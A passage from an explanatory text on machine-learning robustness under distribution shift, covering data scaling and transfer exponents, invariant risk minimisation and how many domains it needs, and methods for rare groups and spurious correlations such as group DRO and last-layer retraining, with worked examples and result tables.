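| Over 1 million | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.588 | 0.524 |

Self-supervision did better on both tests when there were few recordings. With tens of thousands of recordings, supervised training did much better on arrhythmias, probably because four of that test's nine categories were among the six training labels. Supervised training never caught up on predicting sex, which the labels did not cover. Expert labels therefore seem most worth buying when the new hospital needs mostly the same diagnoses as the old one.

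Adding more kinds of labels improved transfer less reliably. On a separate dataset, Li and colleagues increased the number of diagnoses used in supervised training from 9 to 927. In-distribution performance improved consistently, but gains on external data varied widely with the choice of diagnoses.

### The transfer exponent

Li and colleagues also related the excess loss on each outside test to the excess loss on held-out recordings from the training collection:

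excess_shifted ≈ K · (excess_ordinary)^κ

The transfer exponent κ describes how much the shifted excess falls when the ordinary excess falls. Halving the ordinary excess also halves the shifted excess if κ is 1, and reduces it by a smaller proportion if κ is below 1. κ was below 1 in 43 of the 44 combinations of model type and test. It averaged 0.466 for self-supervised transformers, so halving their ordinary excess would cut the shifted excess by about 28%. For supervised transformers the average was 0.128, which corresponds to a cut of about 8%. The averages for ResNets were 0.270 with self-supervised training and 0.133 with supervised training.

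Substituting the power law for ordinary loss into this relation gives a data exponent of κ · β on shifted data. The supervised ResNet had β = 0.39 on ordinary recordings and κ = 0.200 on the arrhythmia test, which gives an exponent of 0.078. Halving its ordinary excess would therefore take about six times as many recordings, while halving the shifted excess would take about 7,000 times as many. This is roughly consistent with the table, where a dataset around 100,000 times larger cut the arrhythmia loss only 2.6-fold.

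The comparison of transfer exponents between training methods is weaker than it looks. Eight of the 44 values are exactly 0.050, which suggests that the fitting procedure had a lower limit there. The paper's headline figure, that self-supervision transfers up to 7.6 times more efficiently, is a ratio with one of those eight values as its denominator. The self-supervised transformer's average also includes an outlier of 1.628, and falls to 0.350 without it. The ordinary losses measure errors in diagnosis for the supervised models but errors in matching segments or filling in heartbeats for the others, so a 10% fall need not represent the same progress in both.

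### Search models

In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pre-trained language models for dense retrieval, a search method that turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 480,000 annotated pairs of queries and relevant passages. They then tested the models on shifted data without further training. For English, this data was 18 datasets from other kinds of search. The loss measured how well a model distinguished the right passage from 256 random wrong ones.

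More annotated pairs lowered the loss more on the shifted tests than on the ordinary one, while a larger model helped more on the ordinary test. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in Chinese. They suggest that larger sets contain more varied examples, though the experiment did not test variety separately from size.

This is consistent with the ECG results, because a larger fall in loss can go with a smaller exponent. When Liu and colleagues fitted model size and data size together, the data exponent was 0.78 for robustness and 1.10 for ordinary performance. Robustness in that fit also includes resistance to deliberately altered passages. If model size were not a limit, halving the excess would take about 2.4 times as much data for robustness and 1.9 times as much for ordinary performance.

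Both exponents are far larger than those for the ECG models, perhaps because the search models started from language models already trained on a great deal of text. At the paper's estimate of 60 cents per example, all 480,000 pairs would cost $288,000. A company could feasibly double that set, though at great expense, but could not increase it a thousandfold.

### When extrapolation is unsafe

Liu and colleagues also estimated from their curves that improving both robustness and ordinary performance by 10% over a leading 7-billion-parameter model would require about 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. This is a large extrapolation, since a model of that size would be about 2,000 times larger than the largest in their fits, which had 87 million parameters.

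Extrapolating over shorter distances can also fail, because different combinations of floor and exponent can fit the same results. Suppose a model's loss is 0.40 with 1,000 examples and 0.30 with 10,000. A curve with no floor and β = 0.125 passes through both points, and so does a curve with a floor of 0.20 and β = 0.30. Between those points the curves differ by at most about 0.005, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. At 1 million examples, the first curve predicts a loss of 0.169 and the second predicts 0.225. When the exponent is small, estimates of how much data is needed are especially sensitive to errors in it. Halving the excess loss takes about 1,000 times as much data if β is 0.10, but only about 200 times as much if β is 0.13.

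A close fit may also depend on very few points. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a study of models that simulate sprays of particles, reports a data exponent of 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.79. But one dataset size dominates the fit, and removing it shrinks the range of the fitted data by a factor of nine. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

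In the ECG data, the self-supervised transformer had by far the larger average data exponent of the two transformers, yet its loss rose on eight of the eleven outside tests between the second-largest range of dataset sizes and the largest. The rises were about 5% at most, but extrapolating from the smaller datasets would have predicted further improvement. One simple check is to fit the curve without the largest dataset and see whether it predicts that dataset's result.

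A change of data source can invalidate a fitted curve. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) related losses on different texts and tasks across more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. Changing the pre-training text moved the curve substantially, whereas changing the network design or model size had little effect. A curve fitted to one hospital's recordings may therefore poorly predict how much another hospital's recordings would help. A falling loss should also be checked against accuracy, because on one set of science questions in the same study, a model's loss followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

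For some shifts, accuracy on shifted data has no reliable linear relation to ordinary accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a new one. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that spurious correlations can bend the relation between the two accuracies into a moon shape.

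Wrong labels can reverse the usual relation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to recognise handwritten digits whose colour was spuriously correlated with the label. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on the ordinary test also did better on the shifted one, but when many were wrong, they did worse on it. Stopping training before the models had memorised the wrong labels preserved the positive relation, so a team that buys cheaper, noisier labels to enlarge its dataset should check accuracy on shifted data during training.

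## Learning from several domains and how many are needed

A team with data from several hospitals, cameras or countries can learn from the differences between them as well as from the examples themselves. A pattern that predicts the label equally well in every training domain is more likely to hold in a new domain than one whose strength varies. Many domain generalisation methods therefore compare the training domains, keep the features with a stable relation to the label, and discard the rest. How well this works depends on the number of domains, even if each one has plenty of examples.

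### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method of that name (IRM) and introduced it with the task of telling cows from camels. Most photographs show cows in green pasture and camels in desert, so a network trained by ERM can learn to classify the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. But if grass appears behind 80% of the cows in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable, and pooling the photographs hides that difference.

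IRM needs the same labelled examples as ERM, plus a record of which domain each example came from. It looks for a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w also minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄ in every training domain e

R_e is the average loss in domain e. The condition means that the best classifier on top of the features must be the same for every domain. Solving this directly is hard, so the practical version uses a penalty instead. In that version Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a number that multiplies it:

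minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · s_e² ], where s_e is the slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1

The slope is zero if making the predictions slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that domain. The constant λ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that both countries supply equal numbers of cows and camels, and that sand is as common behind camels as grass is behind cows. Suppose also that the animal's shape indicates the right answer in 75% of photographs in both countries. In the pooled data, the background rule is right 85% of the time, so ERM selects it over the shape rule. A background rule that is 85% confident is overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second, with slopes of +0.087 and −0.087. These slopes cancel in the pooled data, but IRM's penalty adds their squares, which do not cancel. The shape rule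 has a slope of zero in both countries, so IRM selects it when λ is above about 19. In a third country where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, the background rule would be right 10% of the time and the shape rule still 75%.

This becomes easier as the domains differ more. If the two countries had 75% and 95% instead of 80% and 90%, a λ of about 5 would be enough. If both had 85%, no value of λ would work, no matter how many photographs came from each country.

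Splitting one collection at random does not create new domains, because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create differences, but may also introduce new spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that dataset builders often discard domain information. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the builders of MNIST, the popular version, shuffled it so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Recording the source of each example takes little effort during collection, but the source may be impossible to recover later.

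### How many domains a linear model needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM succeeds in a simple model. They assumed unlimited examples from each domain, so any failure must come from having too few domains.

In their model, each input is a linear mixture of stable and spurious features, both with Gaussian noise. The label y is +1 or −1. The stable features average y·μ_c in every domain, while the spurious features average y·μ_e, which changes with the domain e. If there are more training domains than spurious features, IRM's best solution uses only the stable features, apart from exceptional cases. If there are at least as many spurious features as domains, its best solution also relies on spurious features, as long as the domain averages μ_e are linearly independent.

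The reason is that several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Take a weighted sum of the spurious features, with weights p scaled to length 1. If the noise variance in domain e is σ_e², the best linear classifier multiplies this sum by 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². IRM's condition therefore allows the sum if

p·μ_e / σ_e² is the same number in every training domain

Each domain adds one equation, and each spurious feature adds one weight to adjust. If there are at least as many weights as equations, some choice of weights satisfies all the equations. The resulting weighted sum of spurious features helps predict the label in training, which lowers the training loss, so IRM's best solution includes it. If there are more equations than weights, the only solution is usually to ignore the spurious features.

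For example, suppose photographs have two spurious features, the amount of grass and the brightness, each with a noise variance of 1. The table gives their averages for cows, and the averages for camels are the same with the signs reversed.

| Country | Grass | Brightness | Grass plus brightness | Accuracy using the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, in training | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 92% |
| Second, in training | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 92% |
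| Third, new | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 24% |

The sum of grass and brightness is stable between the first two countries, although neither is stable alone. IRM therefore does not rule the sum out, and accuracy falls to 24% in the third country. Adding the third country to the training data would solve the problem, because no weighted sum of grass and brightness works equally well in all three.

Under this condition, a team with training data from five hospitals can rule out the spurious features only if there are at most four. Hospitals differ in scanners, patients, staff habits and much else, so there are probably more than four. Rosenfeld and colleagues also expect complex data to have far more spurious features than training domains.

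Arjovsky and colleagues were more hopeful, because two domains were often enough in their experiments. They called their own theorem for linear models pessimistic. It requires at least d − r + d/r suitably different domains, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent dimensions the representation keeps. One of their simulations had three training domains and 20 inputs, half of them causes of the outcome. IRM recovered the right weights more accurately than ERM, although the theorem requires 12 domains if the representation keeps 10 dimensions. But a single number set the noise levels in each simulated domain, whereas real hospitals can differ in many independent ways.

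For non-linear models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues found no number of training domains that guarantees IRM will succeed. They constructed a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs close to the training domains and all features for other inputs. On the training data it almost matches the ideal predictor, and its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. In a sufficiently different domain, it behaves like an ERM model on nearly all inputs. Training domains that cover the whole range of possible conditions would prevent this, but then ERM should also do well. The proof shows that IRM's objective cannot reliably exclude such a predictor, but not how often training would produce one.

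### Counting domains and examples separately

A weaker goal is to let the model give several answers when it is unsure, and to require it to work in most new domains instead of all of them. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies models that return a set of labels, such as "cow or camel". Such a model succeeds in a domain if its sets contain the right answer often enough for every label, for example in 90% of cases. A model that always returned every label would meet this target, so the model is also trained to keep its sets small.

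Their theorem for linear predictors gives separate requirements for the number of domains m and the number of examples n of each label in each domain. Up to constant factors, these are

m ≥ Y² · (d + log(2Y/δ)) / ε_m²  and  n ≥ (d + log(2mY/δ)) / ε_n²

where Y is the number of labels and d the number of features. Suppose a predictor meets the target on the examples from every training domain. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short by more than ε_n in at most a fraction ε_m of new domains. More examples per domain reduce ε_n but do nothing for ε_m, which depends on the number of domains.

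With 10 features, two labels, δ = 0.05 and both tolerances at 0.1, the formulas give about 5,750 domains and 2,300 examples of each label per domain, if the unknown constants are 1. Halving the tolerated share of failed domains would require four times as many domains. Far fewer domains may well be enough in practice, because the theorem has to hold for every population of domains that fits its assumptions.

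Those assumptions are strong. The training and test domains must be random draws from the same population, so training on hospitals in rich cities gives no guarantee for rural clinics. The features for each label must also follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance differs between domains only in overall scale. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that if there is no restriction on how domains can differ, no finite number of them is enough for this kind of guarantee with linear predictors on two or more features.

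They also tested neural networks on WILDS datasets, aiming for 90% on every label. On satellite images with three types of land use, ERM met the target in 8% of new domains, and their method, SET-COVER, met it in 72%, with an average of 1.10 labels per image. On tumour images, the share rose only from 63% to 71%, which is within the variation between training runs.

Each patient counted as a domain in the tumour test. This makes domains much easier to collect, but the 43 patients came from only five hospitals. Success on new patients from those hospitals is weak evidence of success at a sixth hospital.

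### Comparisons with ordinary training

Methods designed for domain generalisation have struggled to beat ERM in practice. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ODP-Bench* that no current algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ERM in experiments. They cited earlier work for this rather than running a new comparison. That work included DomainBed, the benchmark from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which found that carefully tuned ERM matched the specialised methods.

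The 2026 comparison on PACS described earlier had more mixed results, with IRM doing worse than ERM and the best method doing better. A specialised method can therefore beat ERM on one benchmark, but one such result is not enough to overturn the general finding.

These benchmarks also offer few domains. PACS has 9,991 images but only four styles, so holding one out for testing leaves three for training. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, three domains can rule out at most two spurious features, and photographs surely differ from cartoons and sketches in more than two ways. IRM's poor score is what we would expect from this limit, although the networks in the comparison are not linear. The score is therefore weak evidence of how IRM would do with dozens of domains.

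### Pairs in place of domains

A team that cannot find more domains may be able to show the model the same object under different conditions. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) uses pairs of inputs that should get the same prediction, such as the same bird against two backgrounds or similar tissue from one patient under two microscopes. The difference between the inputs in a pair shows what the model should ignore.

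GRIT starts with a pre-trained network that stays fixed and turns each input into a list of features z. For each of k pairs, it subtracts one list from the other to get a difference δ_j. It then computes

C = (1/k) Σ_j δ_j δ_jᵀ

and finds the r directions in which the differences are largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of C. It removes these directions from the features of every training example and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. The classifier then cannot respond to any change along the removed directions. The developer chooses r using validation data.

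In the example with grass and brightness, photographing the same cow with different amounts of grass, and then in different light, would reveal the two directions. Removing both would leave the shape, even if all the photographs came from one country. A few staged photographs could therefore replace data from the missing third country, provided someone knew to vary grass and brightness.

Real pairs also differ in ways that matter for the label, for instance because the cow has turned its head. Bai and colleagues bound the cost of this noise. When the number of pairs k is at least d + log(1/η), the extra loss from estimating the directions imperfectly is at most proportional to

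(√s + s) · √( (d + log(1/η)) / k ),  with s = σ² / g

Here d is the number of features, η is the accepted chance that the bound fails, σ² is the noise variance, and g is the amount of variation in the spurious direction that varies least across the pairs. Halving this term takes four times as many pairs. A thousand pairs that vary the grass but rarely the brightness give a small g, so a smaller but more balanced collection can be better.

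The bound assumes that the noise averages to zero and is equally strong in every direction. If the photographer always stood further away when the cow was on sand, the pairs would also differ in the animal's apparent size, and GRIT might remove size even if it helped identify the animal. If brightness were the same within every pair, the classifier would remain sensitive to it. GRIT also assumes that some linear projection of the features has the same relation to the label in every domain, so pairs cannot help if two hospitals use different rules to diagnose pneumonia.

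Bai and colleagues tested GRIT on coloured digits and on birds against different backgrounds. Adding it raised the average out-of-distribution accuracy of all eight training methods they tried, including ERM and a method that focuses on the worst-performing group. It also beat a more common way of using pairs, which penalises differences between the two predictions, in 15 of 16 comparisons. On a dataset of cars with two spurious features, the background and an accompanying object, combining pairs that varied the background with pairs that varied the object gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either kind alone. The spurious features in these tests are known, which makes choosing the right pairs much easier than it would be with data from an unfamiliar hospital.

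### Assuming that few features matter

A team with only one domain and no pairs can still get a guarantee if it assumes that the label depends on only a few features. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider rules that use at most k of n available features. They prove that, with high probability, every such rule that fits all the training examples will have an error of at most ε in a new domain, if the number of examples m satisfies

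m ≥ C · (V + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

V measures how flexible a rule on k features can be, δ is the chance of failure, and C is a constant. The k log n term comes from not knowing which features matter. It only doubles when the number of candidate features rises from a thousand to a million.

The guarantee also requires the features used by the learned rule or the true rule to have the same joint distribution in training and in use. There are at most 2k of these, and the other features can change in any way. If the distributions only partly overlap, the team needs more examples. If a combination of values that is common in use may be up to ten times rarer in training, the team needs roughly ten times as many examples. If the combination never occurs in training, no number of examples is enough.

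Aaronson and colleagues show why the condition must include the features that the learned rule uses. Suppose the label equals x₁, and x₂ is always 0 in training. The rule "x₁ if x₂ is 0, otherwise the opposite of x₁" fits every training example. If x₂ is always 1 in the new domain, the rule is always wrong there, even if x₁ has not changed. The rule uses two features, so only a limit of one would exclude it.

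The theorem suits tables of meaningful measurements better than images, where no small set of pixels identifies a cow. Aaronson and colleagues extend it to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of all the inputs. But for a broad class of these rules, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to n rather than log n.

They illustrated the idea by training models on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then testing them on data from Texas. They used a form of logistic regression that can set the weights of less useful columns to zero, and varied how many columns it kept. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income classes.

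| Columns used, on average | New people in California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Increasing the number of columns from 102 to 702 made almost no difference in California but lowered the score by 9.5 points in Texas. The model with the best California score used 449 columns, and its Texas score was only about half a point below the best there. It is still risky to assume that extra columns are harmless because the California score stays the same. Aaronson and colleagues present the link between extra columns and the lower Texas score as an association, since they could not check whether the two states satisfied the theorem's condition.

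Sparsity also gives no way to choose between two equally simple rules. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the background is as sparse as one based on shape, and both fit every example. The guarantee does not cover the background rule for photographs taken at the beach, because the background has changed, but a team with photographs from a single country could not tell from the data which rule to keep.

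## Rare groups and spurious correlations

A few photographs of cows on sand would show that the background is unreliable, but they may have little effect on a model trained with ERM because they add so little to the average loss. Several methods give such rare examples more influence, and they differ in how many examples need a group label, which records both the animal and the background.

### How a good average can hide a failing group

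Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so the 4,795 images form four groups of very different sizes.

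| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right and all 240 exceptions wrong. Misclassifying every waterbird on land lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 points. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on test images weighted to match the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

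More data with the same proportions would not by itself make a model trained with ERM stop using the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, that relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the training distribution. A model that relies more on the background can therefore score better on an ordinary test set.

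### Importance weighting and effective sample size

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss, and so its effect on each training update, by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where q(x) is how common such an example is in use and p(x) is how common it is in training. The weighted average over the training distribution then equals the plain average over the deployment distribution. To weight by group, a team needs a group label for every training example and an estimate of each group's share in deployment. Without that estimate, a common choice is to give every group the same total weight. A group with no training examples cannot get any weight at all.

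The correction makes the average less precise, because a few examples now carry much of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If losses vary about equally in every group, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average over n_eff cases.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training cases belong to a group that makes up half of the cases in deployment. Each of the 100 gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the other 9,900 gets 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 252,525, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / 252,525 ≈ 396.

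Collecting another 9,900 common cases would raise the effective sample size only to 398, and no number of them could raise it above 400. Collecting another 100 rare cases instead would raise it to 784. The loss is much smaller when the shift is milder. If the rare group made up a tenth of deployment cases, the original 10,000 cases would have an effective sample size of 5,500.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

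Fixed weights take no account of how hard each group is to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the weights during training, with the aim of minimising the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max_g R_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and R_g for its average loss on group g. The version that Sagawa and colleagues introduced keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

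1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and compute the loss L on an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q · L), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the parameters by θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇L.

The constants η_q and η_θ set the step sizes. With η_q at 0.1, a loss of 2 raises the group's weight by 22% before rescaling, while a loss near zero leaves it almost unchanged. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not an estimate of the group proportions in deployment.

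Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. "Equal weighting" in the table means drawing training examples from every group equally often.

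| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal weighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Equal weighting did much better than ERM on the two image datasets but slightly worse on MultiNLI, where it appeared to overemphasise the rare group and do worse on the others as a result. Group DRO did best on all three.

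These results depended on strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With standard settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as ERM. Both models had fitted nearly every training photograph, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero, which left group DRO little to reduce. A much stronger penalty on large parameters raised group DRO's score to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8%.

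Even then, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times larger for a group of 56 images than for one of 3,498. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

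### Why large networks can undo the weights

Example weights influence which mistakes a model makes when it is too small to fit every training example. A larger network can fit them all, so this tradeoff disappears. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

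The usual classification loss explains much of this. Let m be an example's margin, which measures how confidently the network gives the right answer. Once m is large, the weighted loss is approximately

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 50, or about 3.9. That matters when margins are around 2, but hardly at all when they are around 100. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins, and the offset matters less and less.

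Theorists have proved that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, its boundary approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples, however the examples are weighted. Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that something similar happens in ordinary neural networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated their experiments and reached the same conclusion.

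Stopping training early keeps more of the weights' effect. So does a penalty on large parameters, because it limits how far the margins can grow. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not help in Byrd and Lipton's tests. They also point out that using a penalty makes the effect of a weight depend on the penalty's strength, which is awkward because the two settings seem unrelated.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why the solution that training finds can be bad for a rare group. A large network can fit Waterbirds by using the background and memorising the 240 images whose background doesn't match the bird, or by using the bird's appearance and memorising every image in which the bird is hard to recognise. Training tends towards the solution that needs less memorisation, which is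 the one that uses the background if mismatched images are rare and backgrounds are easier to recognise than birds.

In one CelebA experiment, all models were trained with weighted groups. The smallest model had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while the largest made no training errors but had a worst-group test error above 60%. In simulations with balanced groups, however, larger models did better on the worst group.

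This suggests discarding common examples instead of giving them less weight. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small weighted model's 11.3%.

This result is the opposite of what effective sample size (n_eff) would have predicted. n_eff measures the precision of an average loss, which is little help in predicting which of several perfect fits a network will learn. Weighting the groups equally gives the Waterbirds training set an effective size of about 652 images, while cutting each group to 56 images leaves only 224.

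The choice of examples matters as well as the balance between groups. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects small training sets according to the visual concepts they contain. On Waterbirds, random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Random selection with the same group proportions as the paper's selection gave 63.7%, still below the full method. With those proportions fixed, choosing easy examples gave 64.0%, but difficult ones gave only 52.2%. A team that can collect only a few examples of a rare group should therefore probably start with clear, typical cases.

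### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and found a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they showed it the same birds on plain grey. They then trained without the 240 images in which the background didn't match the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on the ordinary test images, but was still 94% on grey.

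Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps what the network has learned and replaces only the layer that turns features into an answer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and compute the features of a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.
3. Train a new last layer on those features, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

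Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the third step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on most images.

The Waterbirds score slightly exceeds that of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. But Kirichenko and colleagues trained the new layer on about 500 validation images, balanced across groups. About 125 of those must have been waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the entire training set. When they took the balanced images from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2%.

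The method works only if the network has already learned useful features. Without pre-training on ImageNet, it reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has too few images to teach a network to recognise birds from scratch. On the much larger CelebA, it reached 85.0% without pre-training. A team with a few thousand images therefore needs a suitable pre-trained network as well as a balanced set. Recent work still builds on this approach. For example, *HSFM* (2026) also freezes the main network and adapts only the part that makes the prediction.

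### What pre-training can and cannot correct

Pre-training gives a model useful features but does not ensure that it relies on the right ones. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes failures on inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, such as night photographs after training on daytime ones, from failures on familiar inputs where the model relies on a bias in that data. The paper concludes that, as a rule of thumb, pre-training helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with biases.

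They prove a version of this for logistic regression. Suppose that the fine-tuning inputs vary only in some directions. Starting from weights w_start, training ends at

w_final = w_data + (the part of w_start perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs)

w_data depends only on the fine-tuning data, so pre-training can affect only how the model responds to kinds of variation that those data lack. For example, if all the photographs show daylight, fine-tuning doesn't change the model's pre-trained response to darkness. But when the background varies and mostly matches the animal, the fine-tuning data determine how much the model relies on the background.

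Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested the idea on altered versions of ImageNet. In one, a colour tint was correlated with the class during training but not in the test. In another, the class frequencies changed between training and test. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness to either change. Their effective robustness was substantial when the test images had tints that were absent from training or were upside down.

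The main exception is when counterexamples are very rare. When 90% of training images had the tint of their class, pre-trained models gained some effective robustness, perhaps because they learned more from the few remaining images. Results from Kirichenko and colleagues fit this explanation. Pre-training raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 74.9% on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, but only from 39.8% to 46.9% on CelebA, where it has 1,387. Part of the Waterbirds gain came from better overall accuracy, which rose by 10 points on average.

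### A small balanced set in place of a large biased one

If pre-training can supply the variety, the fine-tuning set only has to be free of bias, and a small set is much easier to clean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. They took 32 photographs of women and made a copy of each with the hair edited from blond to non-blond, or the reverse, and everything else left the same. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and had high overall accuracy. Although the set contained no men, the model generalized to men better than models trained from scratch.

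This helps teams with little data, because a doctor can check 64 X-rays for misleading patterns in an afternoon, but not 160,000. The images do not need to cover every kind of patient if pre-training has already made the model robust to the differences between patients.

Hair colour is a favourable case, though. The team initialised the CLIP classifier from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it started with some information about the task. A general image model may have much less information about a rare disease. They also chose the learning rate by averaging results over 32 small sets, which a team with only one set of 64 images could not do.

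The approach also requires some knowledge of the bias. To balance a set by selecting photographs, someone must name the misleading attribute and record it for each candidate. A team that balanced its X-rays by age but overlooked the metal tokens would leave the tokens' correlation with pneumonia in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried a simple form of selection, using equal numbers of blond and non-blond women. It also produced a robust model, though editing worked better. Editing requires knowing what defines the right answer and being able to change that alone. When those conditions are met, editing removes even misleading patterns that nobody has listed.

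Group DRO can still help when the groups are only partly known. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

### Inferring the groups without labels

Some methods try to find the rare group automatically. Just Train Twice trains one network, uses its errors to identify training examples that probably belong to a minority group, and gives those examples more weight when training a second network. If the first network relies on the background, it misclassifies waterbirds on land, so the method can find them. The network can also get mislabelled images wrong, so noisy labels make the rare group harder to identify. Spread Spurious Attribute instead learns from a small set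 of images with group labels to predict the groups of the remaining images.

The table gives worst-group accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose ERM models used different training settings from those in the earlier table.

| Method | Group labels in the training set | Use of group labels in the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
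| Just Train Twice | No | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | No | Tuning and training | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% |
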